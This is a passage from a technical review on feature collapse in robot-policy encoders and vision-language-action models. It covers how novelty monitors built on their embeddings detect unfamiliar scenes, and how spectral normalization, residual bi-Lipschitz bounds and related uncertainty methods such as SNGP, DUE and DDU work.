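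These results don't show where the encoder maps novel inputs, because Qi and colleagues computed the measures only on training images. An extra output that is 0 on every training image would change none of the three measures, even if it responded to every foreign object. CDNV can also fall without the encoder discarding any information about familiar scenes. If the spread within two classes stays at 1 while the distance between their means grows from 1 to 10, CDNV falls from 1 to 0.01, but the differences within each class remain.

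A further experiment by Qi and colleagues comes closer to the question. They trained a policy on one version of the pushing task, then retrained it on other versions in turn, with different colours, shapes and distracting objects. Each time, the images of the new version clustered more tightly, while the clustering of the old version stalled or weakened and the policy got worse at it. So images from outside the current training set don't necessarily join its clusters. However, the encoder had already trained on the old version, so those images weren't new to it. The clustering measures would also rise in the same way whether the old images moved into empty space or scattered among the new ones.

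Qi and colleagues also found that with 100 demonstrations of pushing instead of 500, the policy clustered less and performed worse. They therefore pretrained the encoder for 50 epochs to encourage clustering, by minimising a weighted sum of the three measures, and then trained the whole policy with ordinary behaviour cloning for another 50. The baseline used behaviour cloning for all 100 epochs. On four blocks shaped like letters, pretraining raised the average overlap between block and target by 10 to 35 percentage points. For a letter O with a notch, the overlap rose from 0.42 to as much as 0.77. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the gains were smaller, from almost nothing to 9 points. On a real robot arm with 100 demonstrations, the pretrained policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the baseline in 5.

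Pretraining required the true pose of the block in every training image, which the baseline never received, so some of the gain may come from this extra information and not from clustering. A comparison policy whose encoder first learned to predict the pose directly would help separate the two effects. Compressing the embeddings around the task did not reduce task performance here, so a developer who looks only at success rates has no reason to avoid it. Qi and colleagues did not test how this compression affects novelty detection.

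### Controlled changes to a VLA's inputs

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) gave a trained policy novel inputs in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. SmolVLA receives images from a workspace camera and a wrist camera, a written instruction, and eight numbers that describe the robot's state. A transformer network combines these inputs so that each part can influence the representation of every other part. The action head then produces the next 50 commands.

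Their density score measures how poorly the demonstrations cover a new embedding z. It uses a similarity between embeddings,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. The score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

Here Z is the set of demonstration embeddings, k(z, Z) lists the similarity of z to each of them, K is the matrix of their similarities to one another, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration, the formula becomes u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ). Then u is almost 0 at the demonstration itself, rises to about 0.75 at a distance of 1.18ℓ, where k is 0.5, and approaches 1 far away. With many demonstrations, the inverse matrix keeps ten near-identical ones from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence.

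This is the variance of a Gaussian process, and the actions don't appear in it. Fitting the score requires only one pass over the demonstrations and leaves the policy unchanged. Keller and colleagues first rescale the embedding so that it has roughly equal spread in every direction, which makes the distance similar to a Mahalanobis distance.

Keller and colleagues fitted separate scores at several points in the policy. Some use one input at a time (one camera, the instruction or the robot's state), either before or after the transformer mixes it with the others. Two more cover the whole policy. The *context score* averages the mixed representations over each camera and the instruction, then combines these averages with the eight original state values. The *action-head score* uses the last hidden layer of the action head. For comparison, they also trained a second policy and measured how much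 the two disagreed, a common but compute-intensive way to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

For the main test, they trained SmolVLA three separate times on all 379 demonstrations of the ten tasks. They then took 25 starting scenes per task and altered each in 17 ways, from a typo in the instruction to a rotated object. Averaged over the 17 changes, the AUROC for telling altered scenes from clean ones of the same task was 0.81 for the context score, 0.86 for the action-head score and 0.80 for the two-policy ensemble. They ran the ensemble on only 10 scenes per task because it takes more compute. For 12 changes made while the robot was moving, the averages were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.76, respectively.

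These averages rule out a general collapse in this policy, which would have put the scores near 0.5. Matching the ensemble offers only limited reassurance, because two policies trained on the same demonstrations may both ignore the same novelty and agree about what to do, and the ensemble would then miss it too.

The individual changes are more informative because they let us compare the same input before and after the transformer. When a change was visible to both cameras, the table gives the result for the wrist camera, which was more sensitive.

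| Change to the starting scene | Affected input, before mixing | Same input, after mixing | Context score | Action-head score | Two-policy ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in the instruction | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Light dimmed to 40% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Workspace camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
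| Another object moved next to the target | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Target object rotated by 90° | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Arm joints offset by 0.1 radians | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

For the camera images, mixing made almost no difference. The object placed next to the target is the closest match to a spatula on a towel, and the AUROC for detecting it fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The larger drop, to 0.75, came when a single score covered both cameras, the instruction and the robot's state. A change in one camera is then harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in everything else. For this kind of novelty, monitoring the wrist camera alone would have worked better than monitoring the whole policy.

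Mixing can also make novelty easier to detect. In one test, Keller and colleagues gave the policy the instruction for a different task, whose objects were not in the scene. The instruction and the scene were each familiar, so every score computed before mixing was at chance. After mixing, the score on the state's part of the embedding reached 0.99, because the transformer had combined the two inputs and their combination was new.

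However, the camera columns cannot establish whether the whole encoder shows feature collapse, because the "before" scores use vectors that SmolVLA's image encoder has already computed, not pixels. Any detail lost in that encoder is already missing from them. Researchers have reported that fine-tuning can make a VLA lose visual detail. A rotated target scored only 0.71 even before mixing, which could be due to such a loss or to averaging. For instance, if an object affects 2 of an image's 50 patch vectors, averaging shrinks the change by a factor of 25.

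Keller and colleagues also measured whether the altered scenes made the policy fail. Changes that were easier to detect tended to lower the success rate more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. For example, the policy succeeded in 79% of clean rollouts but in none with the wrist camera blacked out, a change that all three whole-policy scores detected perfectly. However, some changes lowered the success rate by about 40 points although the action-head score detected them only moderately well. Such cases are the most important for a robot monitor to catch, and partial collapse is one possible explanation for them.

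In another experiment, Keller and colleagues tested a larger kind of novelty, whole tasks without demonstrations. They trained SmolVLA on three of the ten tasks and on 30 tasks from other parts of LIBERO. The context score was much higher for the seven missing tasks than for the three familiar ones, so the policy did not merge the new tasks with the old. This test is fairly easy to pass. Across tasks, the score's rank correlation with failure was 0.77 on average, but counting each task's demonstrations gave 0.82.

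Predicting which starting scenes *within* a task would lead to failure was much harder. After some fine-tuning on the new tasks, the AUROC was 0.57 for the context score and 0.61 for the action-head score. These low values are not good evidence of collapse either, because the standard starting scenes differ little and 44% of the variation in outcomes was between rollouts that began in exactly the same scene.

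### The missing three centimetres

The reported gripper position offers the cleanest comparison, because here the score before mixing uses the actual input. Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position by 3 cm without moving the arm or changing the images or the instruction. Before mixing, the score on the eight state values detected every such error, with an AUROC of 1.00. After mixing, the score on the state's part of the embedding had an AUROC of 0.69, and the context score had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

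The fall to 0.69 looks like partial collapse, plausibly because the cameras show the gripper, so the policy may have learned to rely on the images and give little weight to the report. Keller and colleagues also count this error among the changes that leave the demonstrated actions correct. If so, ignoring the error is good for the policy, and the training loss does not reward preserving it.

But the transformer isn't the only difference between the two scores. The state's part of the mixed embedding has 960 numbers, which Keller and colleagues reduce to 512 with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps the directions in which the demonstrations vary most and discards the rest. With only eight state values, there was nothing to discard. The transformer might therefore have preserved the error in one of the directions that PCA removed. Keller and colleagues also don't report a comparison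 with SmolVLA before it learned these tasks, so even if the transformer did hide the error, training on the demonstrations may not be the cause.

The fall to 0.50 needs a different explanation. The eight original state values are appended to the context score's input after the transformer and the averaging, so neither the encoder nor the pooling can have hidden them. The remaining possible causes are the reduction of the combined 2,888 numbers to 512 and the calculation of a single distance over all 512.

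PCA is a likely cause, because it tends to keep what correlated inputs share and discard how they differ. Suppose the gripper's position appears twice in the embedding, once as seen by the camera (a) and once as reported (s). Both have a standard deviation of 1, and in the demonstrations their correlation is 0.99. PCA turns them into a shared direction, (a + s)/√2, with variance 1.99, and a difference, (a − s)/√2, with variance 0.01. If it keeps only one, it keeps the shared direction, which has the higher variance.

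If the report is wrong by three standard deviations while the camera image stays the same, the discarded difference changes by 2.12. That is 21 of its own standard deviations, which a monitor tracking it would easily notice. The shared direction changes by the same amount, but this is only 1.5 of its standard deviations. In a real embedding, hundreds of image features may vary with the gripper's position. With 99 perfectly correlated image features instead of one, the shift along the shared direction is only 0.03 standard deviations.

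Keller and colleagues say that feature collapse, averaging and dimension reduction can hide relevant differences, but they do not test which of them hid this one. The PCA explanation is an inference from how they built the score. If it is correct, retraining the encoder would not improve the context score, but monitoring the eight state values separately would catch the error with almost no extra computation.

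The policy kept some information about the false report. The action-head score, which skips PCA, reached 0.62, and so did the ensemble. The ensemble measures disagreement about actions, so the error must have affected the policies' actions somewhat. A linear probe on the state's part of the mixed embedding, without PCA, could measure how much of the error remained there. If the probe could recover the error accurately, the drop from 1.00 to 0.69 would be a fault of the score too.

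### Weak monitors built on the policy's encoder

A policy's embeddings may seem to have collapsed when a monitor that uses them misses failures. For example, in their box-closing experiments, Agia and colleagues compared the policy's own encoder with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and a pretrained ResNet. Neither of these two networks had trained on the robot's task. For each of the three encoders, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the current embedding and those of 50 successful rollouts, then summed the distances over the rollout being monitored.

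| Source of the embedding | Failures caught, familiar boxes | Successes passed, familiar boxes | Average time to alarm, familiar boxes | Average time to alarm, altered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy encoder | 25% | 98% | 16.3 s | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 95% | 15.7 s | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 100% | 95% | 17.9 s | 15.5 s |

On familiar boxes, the policy's encoder did far worse than the two general-purpose networks, CLIP and ResNet. Policy training may have removed the information that distinguishes failing rollouts, but the difference in inputs could also explain the gap. The policy's encoder received point clouds, which are sets of 3D points on the surfaces of objects, while CLIP and ResNet received images. Something that is obvious in an image may be absent from a point cloud, so the encoder may never have received the relevant information. The policy also failed in only 9% of these rollouts,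 so the 25% is based on a small number of failures.

Another problem is that adding up the distances can give failing rollouts higher totals simply because they last longer. A rollout can end as soon as the box is closed, but a failing one may continue until the 24-second limit. The alarms from CLIP and ResNet came late, after about 16 and 18 seconds on average, so some of their success may come from measuring time. The policy encoder's total would also grow with time, but if its distances varied more between successful rollouts, the threshold would be higher and long rollouts might not reach it.

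The Mahalanobis distance may also be the wrong choice, because it treats all familiar embeddings as one cluster although the scene changes greatly as the lids close. An unusual state can lie between the clusters for two stages of the task and still be close to the overall mean. Agia and colleagues also tried nearest-neighbour distances but found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable. They did not compute the same distance on the encoder's input point clouds, which would have shown whether the encoder lost information.

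The altered boxes are better evidence because they were actually novel, and the policy's encoder clearly responded to them. The monitors using CLIP, ResNet and the policy's encoder all flagged every rollout with an altered box, but the one using the policy's encoder took only 1.6 seconds. If the encoder had collapsed altered boxes onto familiar ones, its monitor should have been the slowest. Point clouds may also explain part of this result. Agia and colleagues chose them because a slightly larger object may barely show in an image.

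The results also depend on the task. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the embedding-based monitor performed well because the unfamiliar scenes happened to be the ones in which the policy failed. Agia's doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents the same experiments with the same figures, so it is not an independent test.

### Shown, inferred or assumed?

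None of these studies shows a complete collapse, in which a trained policy gives a novel scene the same embedding as a familiar one. The best evidence for a partial collapse is the fall from 1.00 to 0.69 for the false gripper report. That result comes from one small VLA in simulation and concerns an error that arguably shouldn't change the robot's actions. PCA may also account for some of the fall.

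The broader claim that task training makes policies insensitive to novel inputs is still an inference from the behavior of image classifiers, the flattening of embeddings in regression networks, and clusters like those Qi and colleagues found. These results make collapse plausible, but they describe either a different kind of network or only the training data.

Some work on monitoring assumes an answer to this question. Keller and colleagues say that their method relies on embeddings that separate unfamiliar observations from familiar ones, and that they do nothing in training to enforce this separation. Sala Sisó and colleagues assume that training compresses only information the policy doesn't need. Either assumption may hold for one policy and one kind of change but fail for another, so a developer would have to test it on the policy in question, using changes that ought to alter the robot's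 actions.

In SmolVLA, at least, the easiest improvement would be to score each input separately, which doesn't require changing the encoder. For the object placed beside the target and for the false gripper report, a separate score on the affected input worked much better than one score for the whole policy. Changing how the encoder is trained is worthwhile only if the novelty is missing from every representation a monitor could use.

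## How do spectral normalization and distance-preserving layers work?

Spectral normalization and distance-preserving layers limit how much an encoder can shrink or stretch the distances between its inputs. If the encoder can't shrink distances below a fixed fraction, a scene that is far from every demonstration in input space also gets an embedding that is far from theirs. Spectral normalization by itself limits only stretching. In a residual network, where each block adds a learned term to its input, it can also limit shrinking, but only if each added term has a Lipschitz constant below 1 and the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the input. Image encoders in robot policies almost always fail the second condition, and the best-known classifiers built this way fail both.

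### The bi-Lipschitz condition

An encoder h is bi-Lipschitz if two positive constants L₁ and L₂ exist such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′),

where d is a distance between inputs. The lower bound prevents collapse, because two different inputs can't share an embedding. The upper bound prevents oversensitivity, because a tiny change such as camera noise can move the embedding only slightly.

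The toy encoder from earlier outputs (u, b·v), where u is the position of the towel's edge and v is the height of any object on the towel. It preserves distances along u and multiplies distances along v by |b|. A lower bound of L₁ = 0.25 forces |b| to be at least 0.25, so a spatula with v = 2 is at least 0.5 away from the nearest demonstration. The action head can still give v no weight, so the constraint doesn't force the policy to react to everything the encoder represents. The upper bound keeps |b| from being so large that a tiny measurement error could set off a false alarm. If b were 1,000, for example, an error of 0.001 in v would move the embedding by 1.

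A monitor needs both bounds because familiar scenes determine its threshold. If every familiar scene lies within a distance r₀ of some demonstration, its embedding can be up to L₂·r₀ from the nearest demonstrated one, so the threshold may have to be that high. A novel scene at distance r or more from every demonstration has an embedding at least L₁·r from every demonstrated one. The bounds therefore guarantee an alarm only if r is more than L₂/L₁ times r₀, so this ratio matters more than either constant alone.

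Liu, Padhy and colleagues use the condition in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) to build models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They combine an encoder that preserves distances with an output layer whose uncertainty depends on distance in the embedding space. Their formal definition of distance awareness uses the *average* distance to the training data, which works badly when the data form several groups. For example, if the demonstrations sit at the corners of a square with sides of 2, the average distance is 1.71 from a corner but only 1.41 from the empty centre. A model that followed this definition exactly would be less uncertain at the centre than at a demonstration. Their output layer avoids this because its uncertainty depends mostly on nearby training points.

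Choosing d is harder. Spectral normalization works with Euclidean distance, as Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and a spatula covers 1% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 moves it by the same Euclidean distance. The bounds are the same for both changes, although only the spatula requires the robot to act differently.

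Liu and colleagues show that a bound in terms of pixel distance still implies a bound in terms of a more meaningful distance, as long as the two differ by at most a limited factor. The implied bound weakens as that factor grows. For example, if a change's meaningful distance is ten times its pixel distance, the lower bound is ten times smaller relative to the meaningful distance.

### Spectral normalization

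A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The constant cancels when we compare two inputs, and ReLU never moves two values further apart. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the largest singular value of W. Spectral normalization keeps that value below a chosen coefficient c by repeating the following steps throughout training:

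1. Take a vector v of length 1, chosen at random the first time.
2. Multiply v by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length 1. This multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction that W stretches most soon dominates. This procedure is called power iteration.
3. Estimate the largest singular value as σ̂ = ‖Wv‖.
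4. If σ̂ is greater than c, replace W with c·W/σ̂. Otherwise, leave W unchanged.

For example, let W multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and start from v = (0.6, 0.8). The first estimate is 1.84. One round of power iteration turns v into roughly (0.999, 0.037), and the estimate rises to 2.998. With c = 1, the normalized matrix multiplies the two coordinates by about 1 and 0.17. Weights change little between training steps, so each step can start from the previous step's v and usually needs only one round.

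The estimate of W's largest singular value can't exceed the true value, because W stretches no vector by more than that. But the estimate can be too low, and then the normalized matrix's largest singular value is slightly above c. In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) therefore computed the exact values after training to check that their networks met the limit.

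A convolution applies the same small kernel at every position of an image, so the matrix that describes the whole operation is very large. Treating the kernel itself as the matrix gives only a bound on the largest singular value if the kernel is larger than 1 × 1. Behrmann and colleagues instead run power iteration with the convolution and its transpose, which avoids building the full matrix. In their tests, normalization increased the time for one training step on 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

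Spectral normalization does not prevent collapse. A matrix that keeps u and multiplies v by 0 has a largest singular value of 1, so normalization with c = 1 does not change it. A layer that outputs 0 for every input also satisfies the bound. In the numerical example, normalization even shrank the weaker direction, from 0.5 to 0.17. ReLU also merges inputs, since it maps both −1 and −5 to 0. A plain stack of normalized layers can therefore still give a scene with a spatula the same embedding as a bare towel.

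### How residual connections add a lower bound

A residual block outputs f(x) = x + g(x), where g consists of a few layers and a "skip connection" carries x past them unchanged. Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1. For two inputs x and y,

f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The first difference has length ‖x − y‖, and the second has length at most α‖x − y‖. If they point in the same direction, their lengths add up. If they point in opposite directions, the second cancels at most a fraction α of the first. So

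(1 − α)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − y‖.

Behrmann and colleagues prove both bounds this way. A later analysis by Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, restates the lower bound as 1/(1 + α), which is too high. If g(x) = −0.5x, then α = 0.5 and the block halves every distance, but under the restated bound at least two thirds of each distance would remain.

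The factors multiply across successive blocks, so n blocks scale distances by between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. For eight blocks with α = 0.5, these bounds are 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004 and 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. The upper bound is 6,561 times the lower, so a novel scene is guaranteed to stay further from the demonstrations than familiar scenes only if it starts thousands of times further away.

With α = 0.1, the bounds for eight blocks are 0.43 and 2.14, a ratio of about 5. But each block can then rearrange its inputs only slightly. Liu and colleagues warn that a limit that is too strict pushes the network towards the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In Behrmann and colleagues' tests, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 from 6.8% to 8.7%.

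The bounds describe a worst case in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can, and trained networks can do far better. Behrmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 54 blocks with three convolutions each. At c = 0.9, α can be as high as 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the guaranteed lower bound for the whole network is below 10⁻³⁰. A difference that small would disappear in ordinary computer arithmetic. Yet they could reconstruct the original photographs from the network's features with imperceptible errors, so the network kept the photographs distinct even though the bound was too small to guarantee this in practice.

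### The coefficients people use

Behrmann and colleagues used coefficients from 0.5 to 0.9, which satisfy the condition α < 1. According to Smith and colleagues, work on distance-aware classifiers has typically used coefficients between 3 and 6, which violate it. At α = 3, the lower bound 1 − α is −2, which imposes no restriction. For example, the limit allows g(x) = −x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and makes x + g(x) equal 0 for every input. The coefficient also applies to each layer separately, so two layers at the limit of 3 could give g a Lipschitz constant of 9.

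Liu and colleagues chose looser limits. They tune c on validation data to balance the network's flexibility against how well it preserves distances, but validation accuracy alone doesn't reveal feature collapse.

Training does not necessarily use all the freedom that a loose limit allows. Smith and colleagues tested this on small pictures of clothing. In each of four residual blocks, they checked whether g changed the distance between two images by less than their original distance, after removing fine detail. They found no violations with coefficients below 1. With a coefficient of 6, the condition still held in 92–100% of cases, depending on the block.

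However, it held in 86–100% of cases with no spectral normalization, and in 85–100% with a coefficient of 9. In this test, a loose coefficient added little to what the skip connections and ordinary training already achieved. Mukhoti and colleagues also note that skip connections make a network sensitive to its input even without normalization. The comparison used familiar kinds of images, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on novel ones.

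### Four methods built on distance preservation

DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU, four methods for image classification, made these ideas popular. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still includes all four in its survey of methods that can estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network. A single pass matters for robots, which may not have time to run several policies at every step.

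**DUQ** is the classifier by van Amersfoort and colleagues that measures the distance from an embedding to the nearest class centre. It doesn't use spectral normalization. Instead, it adds a penalty to the loss, essentially

λ(‖∇‖ − 1)²,

where ∇ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The implementation in *probly* (2026) sets λ to 0.5. The penalty is two-sided, because it grows when the output is too insensitive as well as when it is too sensitive.

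However, the penalty constrains the encoder only at training inputs, not on new scenes. It also depends only on the gradient's length, so a model can satisfy it while ignoring some input directions. For example, a toy model that outputs u and ignores v has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it has collapsed v.

The gradient penalty is slow to compute because training has to differentiate through a gradient. Liu and colleagues report that it can also destabilise deep residual networks. DUQ's loss requires discrete classes, so it can't be used directly for a policy with continuous actions.

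**SNGP** (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), by Liu and colleagues, combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process as the output layer. An exact Gaussian process compares every training embedding with every other. With 100,000 images, its similarity matrix has 10 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of images. SNGP avoids this by converting each embedding z into a list of D numbers,

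Φ(z) = √(2/D)·cos(Az + b),

where A and b are random and stay fixed. The dot product of two such lists approximates exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2), the usual similarity between embeddings. For a squared-error loss, the uncertainty is proportional to

u(z) = Φ(z)ᵀ(τI + Σᵢ Φ(zᵢ)Φ(zᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹Φ(z),

where the sum runs over the training embeddings zᵢ, I is the identity matrix and τ is a positive constant. Suppose τ = 1 and 99 training embeddings all have the same Φ, of length 1. The uncertainty there is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, but for a Φ at right angles to it, the uncertainty is still 1. The matrix has only D × D entries however many demonstrations there are, and SNGP can compute it in the last pass over the training data. Like Keller and colleagues' score, this would also work for behaviour cloning.

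When D is fixed, a growing training set eventually fills every direction of Φ, and the approximation's uncertainty shrinks even in regions without data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was clearly uncertain in the gap, but with a million it was as confident there as among the training points. This could matter for large robot datasets, since demonstrations recorded at ten images a second reach a million images in about 28 hours.

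**DUE** (deterministic uncertainty estimation) is van Amersfoort and colleagues' alternative. It represents the training data with a small number of "inducing points", artificial points in the embedding space that move during training to best summarize the data. Training starts by embedding a random subset of the images, clustering the embeddings, and placing an inducing point at the centre of each cluster. It then repeatedly normalizes the weights, evaluates the Gaussian process, and updates the encoder and inducing points together.

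With m inducing points and N training images, the main matrix computation takes time proportional to m²N instead of N³. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and made the model only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier. A policy with continuous actions may need many more, because its embeddings don't have to form a few compact clusters. In the one-dimensional test, DUE remained uncertain in the gap even with a million points. Constraining the encoder is particularly important here because the loss of such a Gaussian process rewards moving embeddings together.

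**DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty), by Mukhoti and colleagues, changes training the least. It trains an ordinary classifier with skip connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class. The density of a new embedding z is

q(z) = Σ_y q(y)·q(z|y),

where q(y) is the share of training images in class y and q(z|y) is that class's Gaussian density. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty.

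Robot monitors already do something similar. For example, Sala Sisó and colleagues' mixture of Gaussians serves the same purpose without needing class labels. To adapt DDU to a policy, a developer could keep such a monitor and add DDU's constraints while training the encoder.

### What breaks the guarantee in a robot encoder?

Smith and colleagues prove that no function from n numbers to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz over all possible inputs. At any image, a smooth encoder with fewer output than input dimensions has directions in which the embedding doesn't change to first order, so a step of length ε moves it by only about ε². After 1/ε such steps in roughly the same direction, the image has moved by about 1 and the embedding by about ε. Making ε smaller therefore gives images about 1 apart whose embeddings are as close as we like, so no positive L₁ works.

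An encoder that turns 150,528 pixel values into 512 numbers has at least 150,016 independent directions with this property at every image. But most arrays of pixels look like noise, and a robot's camera will never produce them. The theorem does not determine whether an encoder could preserve distances among the scenes a robot encounters.

A monitor can miss a novel scene even when the encoder is bi-Lipschitz on familiar scenes. Suppose two numbers (u, v) describe each scene, and v = 2u in every familiar scene. An encoder that outputs only u shrinks all distances between familiar scenes by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2, so it is bi-Lipschitz on them. But it gives the novel scene (1, 5) the same embedding as the familiar scene (1, 2).

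**Downsampling.** Image encoders often reduce resolution with strided convolutions, which are equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding some pixels. If the layer keeps every second value, the row 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, and so does the row 1, 1, 1, 1. Downsampling can therefore collapse fine patterns while preserving coarse ones.

Smith and colleagues use this to explain why normalized networks may work despite the theorem. They prove that a residual block with α below 1 preserves distances between blurred versions of two images if coarse structure dominates the difference between the images. By this argument, the network is more likely to preserve a difference caused by a large spatula than one caused by a thin wire. The full argument requires coarse structure to dominate at every layer. On the clothing pictures, it did so in 86% of cases at the input but only 18–54%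 after the residual blocks. The blocks still preserved the coarse distances in almost every case, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

They also searched for collapse directly. Their algorithm starts from one image and repeatedly changes it in a random direction, after removing the part of each change that would alter the embedding's distance from its starting point. In a trained classifier, it found images that were far from the original but had almost the same embedding. When they inserted blurring filters between the blocks, they could no longer find *coarse* changes that left the embedding almost unchanged, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy. A developer could run the same search on a policy encoder, although it may find only strange patterns that no camera would record.

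Many encoders end with a pooling step that averages the features over all positions in the image. This dilutes local changes, and moving an object can leave the average unchanged.

Some robot policies use a spatial softmax instead, which records the average position at which each feature is active. This preserves the location of a single object, but two equally strong responses at columns 10 and 30 have the same average position as one response at column 20. Normalizing the earlier layers can't restore the information that either kind of pooling discards.

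**Batch normalization** divides each channel by its standard deviation s during training, then multiplies it by a learned number γ. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γ|/s across channels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found values up to about 12 in trained residual networks, with 95% of channels above 1. If a convolution with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9 feeds a batch normalization layer with a constant of 12, the bound for the pair rises to 10.8, and the block loses its lower bound.

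SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, so its coefficient doesn't control this factor. DUE also rescales γ whenever the batch-normalization layer exceeds its limit. This fixes the problem only if the combined limit for all the layers in g is below 1.

**Self-attention.** VLAs consist mainly of transformers, in which self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors. The weights depend on products of the vectors, so the layer's sensitivity grows with the vectors' size.

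A minimal example has three one-number vectors, 0, a and −a. The output for the first is a weighted average of all three, with each vector's weight proportional to e raised to its product with the first. The derivative of this output with respect to the first vector is (2a² + 1)/3. This is 1 for a = 1 and 67 for a = 10, and it grows without bound as a increases, so no Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Every weight matrix in the example is the number 1, so spectral normalization with c = 1 would change nothing.

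Transformers usually rescale vectors before applying attention. This limits the vectors' size, but attention's sensitivity can still be far above 1. Liu and colleagues also apply SNGP to BERT, a transformer for text, but limiting the spectral norms of a transformer's weight matrices doesn't establish the condition their proof requires. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies Behrmann and colleagues' argument to attention layers. If a form of attention has a known finite Lipschitz bound, dividing its output by more than that bound brings α below 1, and the residual block then preserves distances.

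VLAs pose a further problem because they start from pretrained weights. Spectral normalization shrinks every weight matrix whose largest singular value is above c, which changes what the pretrained network computes. A developer can avoid this by setting c above every matrix's largest singular value, but then the constraint initially has no effect.

### Invertible and bi-Lipschitz layers

An encoder can keep a lower bound on distances if no layer reduces the number of values. Behrmann and colleagues replace strided convolutions with an invertible rearrangement of pixels, which *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) describes as a pixel shuffle. The shuffle turns each 2 × 2 square of pixels into one position with four times as many channels. Because it only moves values, it preserves every distance exactly. Five such steps turn a 224 × 224 image with 3 colour channels into a 7 × 7 grid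 with 3,072 channels, which has the same 150,528 values as the image.

If the residual blocks between these steps have α below 1, the whole network is bi-Lipschitz and invertible. We can recover a block's input from its output y by repeatedly computing x ← y − g(x). If g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, starting from x = 3 gives 1.5, then 2.25, then 1.875, approaching the true input, 2. Each round multiplies the error by at most α.

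Invertibility alone is not enough for a density score, because an invertible layer can still shrink distances. A coupling layer, another common design, splits its input into two parts (p, q) and outputs (p, q + t(p)). Subtracting t(p) undoes this for any function t. But if t(p) = 100p, the inputs (0, 0) and (0.01, −1) become (0, 0) and (0.01, 0), so a distance of about 1 shrinks to 0.01. Behrmann and colleagues point out that their residual design, unlike coupling layers, has built-in limits on how much it can shrink or stretch distances.

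A layer without a skip connection can also have a lower bound on how much distance it preserves. For example, a square matrix with singular values between 0.5 and 1 preserves at least half of any distance. A "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with 0, preserves at least a fifth. Together, they preserve at least a tenth. Eight such layers are guaranteed to preserve only 10⁻⁸ of the original distance, compared with 0.004 for the eight residual blocks above.

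All these designs need an embedding with at least as many numbers as the input. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the covariance matrix of a single Gaussian would have about 11 billion distinct entries, compared with about 131,000 for a 512-number embedding. The larger embedding would also retain every shadow, whereas an ordinary encoder can filter shadows out. Van Amersfoort and colleagues rejected fully reversible networks partly because they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

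For low-dimensional inputs, the requirement is easy to meet. SmolVLA's robot state has eight numbers. An encoder could pad this vector with zeros to length 64 and pass it through four residual blocks with α = 0.5, which would preserve at least 1/16 of the distance between any two states. This encoder could not erase the false gripper report in Keller and colleagues' test, although later layers still could by mixing or averaging the state with the images. But a monitor can get the same protection by reading the eight numbers directly.

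## Does preserving input distance make novel inputs easier to detect?

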